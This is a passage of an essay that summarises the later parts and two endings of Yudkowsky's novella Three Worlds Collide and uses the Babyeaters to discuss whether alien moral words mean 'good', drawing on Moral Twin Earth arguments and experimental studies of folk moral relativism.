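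The conversation also reveals that non-consensual sex is legal in this future, and that Akon can't see why anyone would forbid it. The Confessor is old enough to remember our era. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent without abolishing them. Many readers were appalled. The detail complicates any wish to preserve human values as they are, because the humans the reader has been siding with have already changed some of them.

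### The Superhappies' terms

By the fifth part, the crew have a plan for the Babyeaters. They would ask the Superhappies to alter the children's minds so that they never want to eat their own young, and they would sterilise the adults. They would imprison any who resisted or, if that was too expensive, kill most of them and keep a few to preserve their culture. But the Superhappies might do something similar to humans, who couldn't stop them. The crew estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as people. The Superhappies' ship is growing by 2% an hour, which would let it split in two every 35 hours.

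Akon asks the Lady 3rd what her species intends. She proposes to combine the three species' "utility functions", meaning their preferences about how things should turn out, until each species finds the result good enough. The merged utility function would be a single, weighted combination of their preferences. She doesn't give the weights, but she is precise about the changes.

- The Babyeaters must give up eating conscious children, as well as bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. They may still eat their young before consciousness develops. The Superhappies can give these young an instinct to flee and scream, and even to speak simple objections, while delaying self-awareness until after the hunt.
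- Humans must give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. They must also have extra infants and eat most of them at almost the last stage before consciousness. They receive untranslatable 2, which the Superhappies expect to enhance human love.
- The Superhappies will have and eat extra infants on the same conditions. They will come to want more complex pleasures, provided that their total pleasure doesn't fall significantly. They will make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour, though they still won't lie.

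Humans and Superhappies both want the Babyeaters to change, so in return both will take up infant-eating to become more admirable by Babyeater standards. The Lady 3rd, a Superhappy, expects the Babyeaters to refuse, in which case her species will change them by force. She hopes that humanity will be "more reasonable".

The Lord Pilot says no. Akon points out that the Superhappies have offered humans more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, whom nobody had thought of compensating. The two men disagree about what values are. The proposal treats them as things that a species can give up for a fair return, but the Pilot thinks that without them there would be no humans left to receive it. (Whether the return is fair is a separate dispute.)

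The Ship's Engineer then reports that a physical constant in the Babyeaters' archive is ten billion times the figure in human textbooks, and that the Babyeaters' figure is correct. Human physicists had faked theirs to hide the fact that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can blow up a star. Blowing up a star also destroys its starlines, so the crew could save humanity from the Superhappies by destroying the star where the three species met, but they would die doing it.

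The crew are ready to set off the explosion until Akon reminds them of the Babyeater children. The explosion would also cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, who would go on eating their children indefinitely. This is the first time anyone has had to weigh remaining human against so much suffering. Akon decides that ending the suffering matters more, and tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept the Superhappies' offer.

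The Superhappies' representative asks the human leader whether he is allied with the Babyeaters. He says no without thinking, and her ship destroys the Babyeaters' ship. The Babyeaters had rejected her offer, and she expects the attack to speed up the rescue of their children. She estimates that changing the Babyeaters will take several weeks, after which the Superhappies will change humanity too.

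### How readers chose the True Ending

The fifth part stops mid-sentence, as the Pilot lunges forward, screaming, and the Confessor swings his stunner at someone. Yudkowsky supplied two continuations. In the first, the Confessor stuns the Pilot. Yudkowsky kept the second secret and told readers it would become the "True Ending" only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first. *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* dates the challenge to 3 February 2009 and *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* dates the first ending to 4 February, so readers had about a day to suggest it.

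He had written the first ending before he realised another was possible. The labels came from visual novels, interactive stories that often have two endings, one of which is what really happened in the story's world. Readers would get both endings, and what they said would affect only the labels.

Several readers found the missing option, which was to destroy the star of Huygens, one jump back towards Earth, instead of the star at the meeting place. The Superhappies could then still reach the Babyeaters, but not the rest of humanity. Other readers guessed that the Confessor would stun Akon. The secret ending combined the two ideas and became the story's true ending.

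### The two endings

In the Normal Ending, subtitled "Last Tears", humanity accepts the bargain. Huygens survives and the Babyeaters' conscious children are saved. In return, humans undergo the change in their nature that the Pilot couldn't bear. They might well be glad of it afterwards, but on Yudkowsky's fixed-computation view that wouldn't show they had been right to accept the bargain. He had said much the same about a pill that would make him want to kill people.

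In the True Ending, "Sacrificial Fire", the Confessor stuns Akon and takes command. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was honest and would have kept his word, which the Confessor couldn't allow. Akon's honesty had already been useful, since he believed what he told the Superhappies and they let the ship leave. The crew that began by refusing to strike first now go back on Akon's acceptance, though he had given it only for himself and told the Lady 3rd that he couldn't speak for all humankind.

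Destroying Huygens takes three hours and 41 minutes. To warn the colony quickly, the crew stake almost everything they own on a prediction market, where people bet on future events and prices serve as probabilities. They bet that the starline to Earth will close and that everyone still in the system will die. The planet has 15 billion inhabitants, and its President says there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the children. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, but her own Confessor stuns her.

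Before that, she had asked whether the aliens meant to wipe out the human species. The crew replied that the two species' values were incompatible and that the aliens were skilled with biotechnology. Nobody on Huygens hears the terms of the offer. Refusing it means that the 15 billion die, except those who escape. Whether refusal is worth those deaths depends on whether changing humanity's values would amount to destroying humanity. Saving the Babyeater children is no longer a reason to accept, because the Superhappies can save them either way.

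In the epilogue, the crew have about nine minutes until the blast reaches them. The Confessor admits to a rape and murder he committed at seventeen, and hopes that what he is doing now makes up for it. He also compares the crew to the officer who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. He says people can kill on that scale if they only have to press a button and believe they are right. The Pilot asks whether he means they were wrong. He means only that the belief is enough to make people act, whether or not it is true, and the same could be said of the Babyeaters and the Superhappies.

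The Lady Sensory suggests that nothing they do now matters, since nobody will live with the consequences. The Engineer, whose home planet they have just destroyed, wishes the blast would hurry up. She tells him that he doesn't have to hurt, since the Confessor could stun him and he would never wake up. He refuses, because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right." He also tells her that she is wrong about these last minutes, which are as real as any others.

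## When an alien calls something good, does it mean what we mean?

### One word, two translations

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the human ship's translation program searches for places where the aliens' archive lines up with the human one, then tries to match the ideas in each. It translates one Babyeater word as "eat babies", but the Xenopsychologist translates the same word as "good". The program's translation gives what the word literally describes, while hers is based on how the Babyeaters use it to praise one another and to decide what to do.

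A word's literal meaning can be a poor guide to what people now mean by it. "Disaster" comes from an old expression for a bad star, but someone who calls a train crash a disaster doesn't mean that the stars caused it. The Babyeaters' word for "good" may have changed in the same way. They apply it to the humans because the humans haven't fired on them, which makes sense if the word covers decent behaviour in general. If it still referred only to eating children, the Babyeaters would have been guessing, with little evidence, that humans eat their children.

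Yudkowsky thinks "good" mistranslates the alien's word. In a comment under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, he says that humans and Babyeaters are talking about different subjects rather than disagreeing about one, and that a translation program that uses "morality" for both has made an error. "Morality is about how to save babies, not eat them", he writes, and adds that everyone knows this and happens to be right.

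He expects the disagreement to disappear once the translation is fixed. The Babyeaters would agree with us about what is moral, and we would agree with them about what is "babyeating". Both would also accept, as a physical fact, that the two species find different considerations compelling. If so, the translation program's comic first attempt was more accurate than "good".

He treats the Pebblesorters the same way, and has called "should" and "Pebblesorter::should" separate concepts. (Programmers use the double colon to show whose version of a function they mean when two share a name.) This is easy to accept with pebbles. A Pebblesorter who says that a heap of 8 should be scattered isn't making a claim about ethics, and humans have no reason to deny what it says. It is harder to accept with the Babyeaters because they seem to be talking about something we care about.

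### Why should humans own the word?

A commenter under the same post accused Yudkowsky's theory of chauvinism, asking why we should do what we prefer rather than what the Babyeaters prefer. The commenter thought the honest answer was "because that's what we prefer", and that people dislike it because it seems to let human cultures trample one another too.

Yudkowsky answers instead that children shouldn't die, and that they should live, be happy and have fun. His answer doesn't mention humans. The structure of the human brain explains why he finds it convincing, but he doesn't offer that structure as a reason to save anyone. If he did, he says, he would be a relativist and would have to add that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it.

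Another commenter replied that a relativist could accept nearly all of this, but would say "the morality that humans in fact have" where Yudkowsky says "morality". The critics said that he could have called countless other standards "right", and that he found this one by looking at human beings.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) made a related complaint in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a reply to a later essay in which Yudkowsky argued that moral judgement is logic "all the way down". Pigliucci objected that logic needs axioms. Yudkowsky had assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, and Pigliucci thought that only the biology of conscious social animals could justify this assumption. A reader of his blog suggested that the two disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, since biology could explain why humans care about this standard without being part of the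 standard.

That is a good defence of Yudkowsky's reason for saving a child. But we still have to explain why the English word "good" refers to this standard rather than another, and the explanation will have to mention English speakers. So the word's meaning depends on us, even if the standard it refers to would have been the same without us.

A third critic rewrote Yudkowsky's verdict with Spaniards in place of Babyeaters. In this version, morality is about protecting freedoms, so when Spaniards talk about *ética* they must mean something else, such as "familydutyhonoring". This is absurd, because *ética* means "ethics". In a nastier version, a defender of slavery avoids answering abolitionists by saying that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, so they aren't disagreeing with him about morality and are only discussing "abolitionism".

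Yudkowsky can reply that slaveholders and abolitionists have the same evolved psychology, so they share a standard and one side is wrong about what it requires. But this reply depends on a guess about human beings. If two groups of people would still disagree after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments, then on his theory they have different standards, as humans and Babyeaters do. They couldn't easily tell, because an argument between people with different standards can sound exactly like one between people who share a standard.

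### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers were already arguing about a very similar case, which starts from a 1975 thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water". Suppose an Earthling says "water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H₂O". Most philosophers think that both are right and that they aren't disagreeing, because each word refers to the liquid its speakers have been dealing with all along.

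Some moral realists, including Richard Boyd and David Brink, hoped that "good" worked like "water". Some natural property, perhaps to do with human flourishing, would guide our use of the word over time and correct our mistakes. "Good" would refer to that property even if nobody could yet say what it was, just as people talked about water before they knew any chemistry. Moral facts would then be part of the natural world. Yudkowsky's view is similar, although his standard is an enormous computation rather than a property that science might discover.

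In papers from 1991 onwards, Horgan and Timmons answered with Moral Twin Earth. Its people have words that sound like "good" and "right", and they use them much as we do. They reason with them about well-being, usually try to do what they call right, and give it special importance when making decisions. But a different property guides their use of the words. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* sets out a version in which we tend to call an act good if it maximises happiness, while they tend to call it good if they could will everyone to act that way.

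Now suppose that killing one innocent person would save many others. An Earthling calls it good and a Twin Earthling says it is not good. Horgan and Timmons's argument then goes as follows:

1. If "good" refers to whatever property guides a community's use of it, the two planets' words refer to different properties.
2. If the words refer to different properties, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling aren't really disagreeing.
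3. But they are really disagreeing.
4. So "good" doesn't simply refer to the property that guides a community's use of it.

The third step is a judgement about the case, and Horgan and Timmons expect nearly everyone to share it. Psychologists have since asked ordinary people about cases like this. Väyrynen points out that the second step is more controversial than it looks, because some philosophers think people can genuinely disagree even when their words refer to different things.

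Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, retell the story with Martians. They say that if humans and Martians met, learned each other's languages and began to trade, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it treats this argument as a misunderstanding, because it ties the meaning of a word too closely to how one group happens to use it. The LessWrong commenter used "chauvinism" for acting on our own preferences over other people's, whereas Horgan and Timmons object to defining a real dispute out of existence. Yudkowsky's verdict on the Babyeaters defines the dispute out of existence in this way, and he is happy to accept that.

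Horgan and Timmons also give a version of the Spaniards objection that uses real people. According to Putnam, his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick believed that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible, and objected even to public schools. Both men had thought about the question carefully, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more thought would have led them to agree. If they would still have disagreed, Boyd and Brink's theory would imply that the two philosophers couldn't translate each other's moral vocabulary. Horgan and Timmons call it "a particularly desperate thing to say" that the two would have agreed in the end.

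It isn't clear that Horgan and Timmons's judgement applies to the Babyeaters. Both standards in Moral Twin Earth already have human defenders who argue with each other, so the dispute sounds like a familiar moral debate. Väyrynen asks what would happen if the two planets kept reasoning well. If their views gradually converged, we would naturally say that they had been talking about the same thing all along. If they never did, even without bias or bad luck, he thinks it is no longer obvious that their words refer to the same thing. The Babyeaters fit this second case, because Yudkowsky wrote them so that good reasoning would not bring them to agree with humans.

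"Correct" governs the Pebblesorters' lives even more completely than "good" governs ours, since they think making heaps is the only good reason to eat. Yet hardly anyone would translate their word as "morally good". To count as a moral word, a word evidently has to be about roughly the right things, such as how people treat one another, as well as play the right role in their decisions. The Babyeaters' word lies somewhere between our "good" and the Pebblesorters' "correct", because they use the same moral vocabulary to praise honour, friendship and loyalty and to condemn a parent who spares a child.

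### Enemies and wrongdoers

The philosopher Gilbert Harman used aliens to defend relativism in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He imagined beings from outer space who have no concern for human life or happiness, and so no reason to avoid an action just because it would injure us. Harman thought we would fight them and regard them as dreadful enemies, but it would be odd to say they ought not to attack us, or that it was wrong *of them* to do so.

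He called judgements like "you ought not to have done that" inner judgements. He argued that when we make one, we assume that the other person has reasons to act differently, and that those reasons come from an agreement or understanding we share with them. We can still make other negative judgements about someone outside the agreement, such as calling them savage or an enemy, and we can fight back.

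The Babyeaters differ slightly from Harman's aliens in that they have an understanding with the humans that neither ship will strike first. If the Babyeaters had fired, a human could have said that they ought not to have, and they would probably have seen the point. But on Harman's view, the human could not tell a Babyeater that it ought to have spared its child, because the Babyeater knows everything the human knows about the child and still sees no sufficient reason to spare it.

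Harman and Yudkowsky agree about what would motivate a Babyeater but disagree about whether the word "ought" applies to one. Harman thinks it applies only to someone who has a reason to comply, so he would not use it here. Yudkowsky thinks the Babyeaters ought not to eat children, though he doesn't expect this to change what they do. On his view, they would cheerfully agree that they ought not to if they understood the English word.

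### The same exchange on four accounts

Suppose a Babyeater says, "Eating children is good", and a human answers, "No, it is not." Whether the human has contradicted the Babyeater depends on how each of them uses "good".

| Account | Do they contradict each other? | Is either mistaken? | Why does it feel like a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | No. Their words name different standards | Neither, unless the Babyeater is using the human word | The translation hides the change of subject, and they want different things |
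| Speaker-relative standard | No. Each means "good by my standard" | Neither, if each applies their own standard correctly | Neither mentions the standard aloud |
| Shared practical role | Yes | One of them is, but the role alone doesn't show which | They give opposite answers to one question |
| Expressed attitude | Not about any fact, but their attitudes clash | Neither is mistaken about a fact, though each rejects what the other says | Each is opposing what the other supports |

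The fixed-standard account has a strange consequence once the Babyeater learns good English. If it uses "good" to mean what humans mean, its claim that eating children is good is false, and it should instead say, "Eating children is terribly wrong, and I must get on with it." A human who talked like that would seem insincere or mad. Yudkowsky can reply that this is because humans care about what is wrong, and that for a Babyeater the remark would be no odder than a human saying that a heap of 8 pebbles is incorrect and leaving it alone.

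Horgan and Timmons illustrate the speaker-relative account with two people discussing "the national president". Jones says the president is a crook and Smith says the president isn't. If they come from different countries, they may both be right, and once they realize they mean different presidents, they have nothing left to argue about. But a human and a Babyeater who realized they had different standards would still argue, or at least still be appalled, and the relativist has to explain why.

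Yudkowsky thinks a relativist must say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it, but she may not have to. She could judge people in that imagined case by the standard she actually holds, and by that standard their eating babies would still be wrong. It is then hard to find much difference between her view and Yudkowsky's, except that she is willing to call the Babyeaters' standard a morality.

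On the shared-role account, "good" in both languages is the word people use to settle what to do and whom to praise or blame. This account best fits the human's "no", but it doesn't explain what would make one of the speakers right. Horgan and Timmons argue that the truisms everyone accepts about morality can't do this either, because they are too thin to pick out one property. The Babyeaters would accept many of these truisms, since they also think that good people make sacrifices and that cheats deserve punishment.

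On the expressed-attitude account, "good" doesn't have to name a property, because the human's "no" rejects the Babyeater's attitude. The account has difficulty when "good" appears inside a longer sentence. A Babyeater might say, "If eating children is good, then hiding a child is treason." Someone can say this without approving of eating children, so "good" must contribute something to the sentence besides the speaker's approval. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, and expressivists have developed elaborate theories to solve it.

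### Do they just want different things?

Anyone who denies that the speakers contradict each other can still explain the hostility simply, since the human wants the children to live and the Babyeater wants to eat them. Two people bidding for the same house are in conflict even if they agree about everything, whereas two historians can disagree about the date of a battle without wanting incompatible things. On this view, the human and the Babyeater have conflicting desires, like the bidders, but mistakenly think they disagree about a fact, as the historians do.

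David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) develops a version of this reply on behalf of naturalistic realists. Merli proposes that moral judgements describe facts, but that "the last ought before action" expresses an attitude. This is the "ought" that someone reaches after weighing everything, moral or otherwise. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling could both be right in what they say about morality and still clash over whether to kill the innocent person. The proposal nearly fits Yudkowsky's novella, in which both species agree about all the facts and then fight. But Yudkowsky doesn't seem to allow them a common final "ought", since he takes "should" to refer to the human standard.

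We can test the practical reply by removing the practical conflict. Suppose the Babyeaters died out a million years before the humans found their archive. Nobody can save the children now, so nobody's plans conflict. A human who reads "eating children is good" will probably still want to say "no". The human may well wish the children had lived, while the Babyeater who wrote the sentence was glad to have eaten them, but this is a conflict of attitudes, not plans. To cover this case, the practical reply has to become very close to the expressed-attitude account.

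The opposite test is a conflict without moral language. A villager and a hungry tiger want incompatible things, but nobody would say that they disagree. The Babyeaters, unlike the tiger, give reasons and assign blame. They could tell the humans that sparing children is wicked, and they have stories in which heroes exterminate aliens for it. A clash of aims explains why a human would tell a Babyeater to stop, but it doesn't fully explain why the human would also tell it that it was wrong.

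Still, the practical reply explains the crew's behavior well. The Confessor doubts that argument would change the Babyeaters' minds, and people soon discuss using force. The Superhappies propose a trade. People with conflicting aims might reasonably do any of these things, but historians who disagree about a fact, such as the date of a battle, can't settle it by each giving up ten years.

### How much are our judgements about alien words worth?

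Horgan and Timmons treat the judgement that the two planets disagree as evidence about language, as linguists treat a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. They think such evidence is often very powerful, though it can be overturned. The philosopher Janice Dowell thinks it has no evidential value in this case. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014), she first points out that the usual description of the case begs the question, because saying that the Twin Earthlings use the words "good" and "right" already assumes that they mean what we mean. She therefore renames their words "G" and "R".

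The novella has the same problem. The Xenopsychologist tells the crew about the Babyeater "word for good" before anyone has asked whether the word means "good". Readers might react differently if she had said that the Babyeaters have a word, "G", which they apply to eating children, honouring agreements and being loyal to the tribe.

Dowell mainly argues that Moral Twin Earth asks for a different kind of judgement from Putnam's case. Putnam asks English speakers whether XYZ is water, which only requires them to use their own word. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in a language they don't speak means the same as one of theirs. People can use "right" competently without being good at judging whether a word in another language means the same thing.

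She supports this with facts about how children learn words. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many learned from a single encounter, and moral words are among the early ones. If knowing the word "right" included knowing which foreign words match it, a small child would need "the skills of a field linguist engaged in radical translation". No one would say that knowing the word "elm" requires those skills. A speaker can talk usefully about elms without being able to tell, from a description of how some imaginary people talk, whether one of their words means "elm".

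She adds that meaning is a theoretical notion, which linguists use to explain how people communicate and coordinate. We wouldn't ask passers-by whether two biological processes were of the same type and treat their answers as evidence for a biological theory, and she thinks we shouldn't do the equivalent with imaginary languages.

If Dowell is right, a reader's feeling that the Babyeater and the human really disagree is no evidence against Yudkowsky, nor is a feeling that they are talking past each other evidence for him. To support his view, he would need an independent theory of how words get their meanings, which the novella can't supply.

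The best answer to Dowell is a case that doesn't involve a foreign language. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu (2018) imagines that you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows you come from one of two nearly identical planets, but not which. She asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. You think about it and say it would be wrong.

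The nurse then explains that the people of D-Earth would agree with you. Respect for persons has guided their moral concepts for thousands of years. On C-Earth, total happiness has guided people's moral concepts instead, and everyone there thinks you should push the man. She later tells you that your ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. Should you conclude that pushing him is right?

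Sinhababu thinks the natural answer is no. The news doesn't settle the question, but it would if "right" worked like "water". If you had said that water was H₂O, and then learned that you came from Twin Earth and had a head injury, you would accept that water was XYZ. Similarly, if you remembered your friend Ben as short, but the nurse showed you that the person you had always called Ben was tall, you would accept that he was tall.

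You reach this verdict in your own words, and it is about pushing a man off a bridge, not about what anyone means, so Dowell's objection doesn't apply. The theory of meaning she prefers, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, also gives the usual answer about water. Sinhababu argues that if our judgements are right about water, it is hard to see why they should be wrong in such a similar case.

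The practical reply doesn't help much here either. The astronaut could say, "Then I suppose pushing him is morally right, but I don't care that much about morality." Sinhababu objects that the facts about C-Earth gave the astronaut no reason to abandon the moral belief.

Readers who are already inclined to push the man may not be persuaded by this. For them Sinhababu offers K-Earth, where people's use of "right" tracks killing strangers. We can also substitute a planet of human-looking Babyeaters. If the nurse told you that you came from there, you might be horrified by your relatives, but you wouldn't conclude that eating children was good.

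Another of his cases, Grim Arc, takes place on a single planet. Its people have moved towards equality in recent centuries, but this may be only an interruption. Sexism, racism and deference to the rich may be the strongest influences on their use of "right" over the whole of history, past and future. Sinhababu says that learning this about our own planet wouldn't make him believe that sexism was right. The novella raises a similar question when Akon can't see why anyone would forbid non-consensual sex. If a word's long-run use decided what it referred to, Akon's society might have a better claim than the reader to know what "right" meant.

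These cases count against any account on which a speaker's community decides what "good" refers to, including relativism that appeals to the standards of one's culture. Yudkowsky would give the same answer about Grim Arc, since he denies that changing humanity would change what is right. The astronaut case is harder for him. If the astronaut's brain before the crash determines which standard "right" names, the nurse's news should largely settle the question, and it doesn't seem to. If the brain after the crash determines it, the astronaut means something new by "right" and has no reason to worry that the injury has damaged their moral judgement, though that worry seems very sensible.

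Yudkowsky has a possible reply, because his standard includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. The injury might have changed the astronaut's first reaction and left the rest of the standard intact. The astronaut would then have to find out whether the reaction was a mistake as anyone would, by thinking harder about the man on the bridge.

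## What do ordinary people say about moral disagreement with aliens?

Horgan and Timmons expected nearly everyone to think that the inhabitants of two planets with different moral standards could still really disagree about morality. Many philosophers go further and assume that ordinary people are moral objectivists, who believe that when two people give opposite answers to a moral question, at least one of them must be wrong. In 2011 a team of philosophers and psychologists tested that assumption using the example of an alien who cares about pentagons.

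### Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar

Earlier experiments had supported the philosophers. In one from 2004, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. About 78% of participants thought one of them was right and the other wrong. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that people answered this way because they assumed John and Fred came from the same culture. They compared morality to the seasons. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, we assume one is mistaken, but if an American and an Australian disagree, we remember that the answer depends on the hemisphere.

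The researchers gave 223 philosophy students at Baruch College in New York two short cases. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students had to imagine that a classmate thinks the act is morally wrong and that someone else thinks it is morally permissible. The researchers varied who this other judge was:

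- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college who likes watching football
- a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

Each student read about only one of these judges, then rated their agreement with the statement that "at least one of them must be wrong" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Students tended to think that someone had to be wrong when the other judge was Sam, but that both could be right when it was a Pentar.

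The students disagreed a lot, which these averages don't show. The standard deviation for each judge was more than two points on a seven-point scale. Many students probably felt sure that the classmate and the Pentar could both be right, while a good number felt sure that they couldn't.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 students in Singapore because American students might just think it rude to call another culture's morality mistaken. They found the same pattern, but the effect was weaker. The identity of the judge accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% in New York.

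They also showed all three judges to 61 students in Charleston. When people see cases side by side, they often even out their answers if they regard the difference as a bias. These students didn't, and their averages were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. With another 118 students, they changed the nationality of the killer and the stabber from American to Algerian, which made no overall difference. The participants seemed to care about where the judge came from, not where the act took place.

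To check whether people would say that a distant tribe can be right about anything, the researchers asked 88 students at Duke University about a Mamilon who thinks that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, or that pasta grows on trees. The average was 5.5, so most thought that someone had to be wrong. The average was only 3.3 for a Mamilon who saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or with going shopping instead of taking a friend's sick child to hospital as promised.

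A final experiment, with 90 students, distinguished being incorrect from having no good reason for a belief. In the moral cases, the students tended to deny that one of the judges had to be incorrect (2.9), but they leaned slightly towards saying that at least one had no good reason for their view (4.4). I find this hard to reconcile with relativism, because if the Mamilon is right by Mamilon standards, those standards would seem to be a good reason for the Mamilon's view.

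Sarkissian and colleagues think that people become more relativist as they engage with radically different perspectives. Joshua Knobe, one of the team, had explained this idea to a general audience in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010). The idea would also explain why earlier studies had found relativist answers more often among people who were open to experience and good at explaining views they didn't hold. But the study's few lines about pentagons gave participants little of a perspective to engage with.

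Alternatively, people may be responding to how many others share a view. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) reports experiments in which people treated consensus as evidence that a claim was universally true. Even those who rejected universal moral truths tended to regard highly unusual positions as mistaken. Sam presumably disagrees with almost everyone around him about killing children, whereas readers may assume that all Pentars share the Pentar's view. A Babyeater who praises the winnowing likewise agrees with the rest of its species.

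### What would people say about a Babyeater?

Someone could think that a Babyeater is mistaken, is judging by another standard, or isn't making a moral judgement at all. The 2011 question doesn't separate these opinions well. People who think the Babyeater is mistaken should agree that at least one party must be wrong, and people who think it is judging by another standard should disagree. But someone who thinks that an alien's "good" isn't a moral word has no suitable answer. They might disagree because they don't think anyone has made a moral mistake, and the researchers would then count them as leaning towards relativism.

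The wording also makes this last opinion hard to hold, because it describes the Pentar as considering the act "morally permissible", much as the Xenopsychologist told the crew about a "word for good".

Yudkowsky could defend a rating at either end of the scale. If the Pentar really believes that killing the child is morally permissible, he would say the Pentar is mistaken. If "morally permissible" is a bad translation of a Pentar phrase meaning "doesn't lose us any pentagons", he would say the student and the Pentar could both be right, since they are talking about different things. So a low rating could come from a relativist or from someone who shares Yudkowsky's objection to relativism.

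The Pentars' psychology is more like the Pebblesorters' than the Babyeaters', so people's answers about the Mamilons may be a better guide to what they would say about the Babyeaters.

### Did the Pentar know that stabbing hurts?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that many participants assumed the Pentar didn't know the passer-by objected to being stabbed. These participants might excuse the Pentar's judgement without being relativists, because they would think it had a different act in mind.

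The researchers first repeated the experiment with 615 American adults recruited online. The averages were 5.8 for Sam, 4.9 for the Mamilon and 4.3 for the Pentar. They then asked participants what they had assumed. Agreement that the judge understood the victim's aversion to being harmed, on another seven-point scale, fell from 5.7 for Sam to 3.4 for the Pentar. But misunderstanding explained only part of the result, since the gap between Sam and the Pentar shrank only from 1.5 points to 1.1 when the researchers allowed for the assumptions they had measured for every judge.

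In the next experiment, 244 people were also told that the child was healthy and that the passer-by was innocent and unwilling. Instead of answering on a scale, they chose one of three options: only the person who condemned the act was correct, both were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. When the other judge was a fellow American, 82% chose "only one correct", compared with 74% for a Mamilon and 53% for a Pentar.

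Participants' explanations suggest that they excused the Pentar for different reasons. One wrote that its view was "correct in the eyes of her people", which an objectivist could accept. Another thought that a being without emotions or pain couldn't tell right from wrong. That is close to saying that the Pentar isn't making moral judgements, which wasn't one of the three options.

Sousa and colleagues then told 238 people exactly what a Pentar called Velvet could feel and understand.

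| Velvet's psychology | Only one correct | Both correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain and love, and understands that stabbing hurts humans | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Feels neither, but understands that stabbing hurts humans | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Feels neither and doesn't understand | 48% | 34% | 18% |

The researchers concluded that understanding mattered and feeling didn't matter much, and the first column supports this. But among Pentars that understood, taking away the feelings raised "both correct" answers from 6% to 23%, so alien psychology may still have made some people more relativist. The researchers also changed what Velvet thinks. Only the Pentars that understood tell themselves that the act isn't wrong even though it causes an innocent person pain, and this may have made them sound more callous.

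The Babyeaters know that their children suffer and want to live, so they most resemble the version of Velvet who feels and understands. This suggests that most Americans would call a Babyeater wrong. However, the stabbing that Velvet judged was pointless, whereas the winnowing is a sacred custom.

The last experiments by Sousa and colleagues described acts that were common practice among the Mamilons and asked participants whether an outsider was correct to call them inherently wrong, whatever the local norms. When a father killed a healthy child for being unattractive, 92% agreed with the outsider, compared with 37% when the child was dying of a contagious disease. When an elder stabbed a young man's arm to show his power, 81% agreed, compared with 43% when it was a rite of passage. The researchers argue that people call a harmful act objectively wrong when they see it as unjust. Their participants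 would probably have seen the Babyeaters' winnowing as unjust to the children, though perhaps less clearly after reading the Xenopsychologist's history of it.

### Disagreeing when nobody has to be wrong

Horgan and Timmons's argument requires that if two people's moral words refer to different properties, they aren't really disagreeing. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe (2018) tested the closely related assumption that if two people disagree about morality, at least one must be saying something false.

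In another version of the story about Dylan and his knife, a human called Jim overhears someone say that Dylan did nothing wrong, and replies that what Dylan did was morally wrong. The researchers asked some participants whether at least one of the two judgements had to be incorrect, and others whether Jim and the other speaker disagreed. In an experiment with 521 people, the averages were 4.2 for "incorrect" and 5.8 for "disagree" when the other speaker was a Pentar. They were closer together, at 5.4 and 6.0, when the other speaker came from Jim's own culture.

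In an earlier experiment with 248 people, Khoo and Knobe asked whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No" to the Pentar, and whether one of them had to be incorrect. The average rating was 5.4 for the first question but only 3.8 for the second. A further experiment included a Pentar who believed in Napoleon's helicopter. In that case, both averages were high and didn't differ significantly, so the gap seems to depend on the disagreement being moral.

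Khoo and Knobe compare moral disagreement to an exchange in which one person says "Let's get a coffee" and another replies "No, let's get a beer." Neither has said anything false, but they disagree because their proposals are incompatible. On Khoo and Knobe's account, an assertion is also a proposal about what everyone in the conversation should take for granted, so a human and a Babyeater could disagree about eating children even if each spoke truly by their own standard.

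These results challenge the second step of Horgan and Timmons's argument, but the third, that the two planets really disagree, still looks rather plausible. One weakness is that different people answered the two questions. The averages show that the questions aren't interchangeable, but we can't tell from them how many people would have said both that Jim and the Pentar disagree and that neither need be wrong.

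All three teams asked a version of the "at least one must be wrong" question, so their results can be compared. About half of Khoo and Knobe's participants answered that question.

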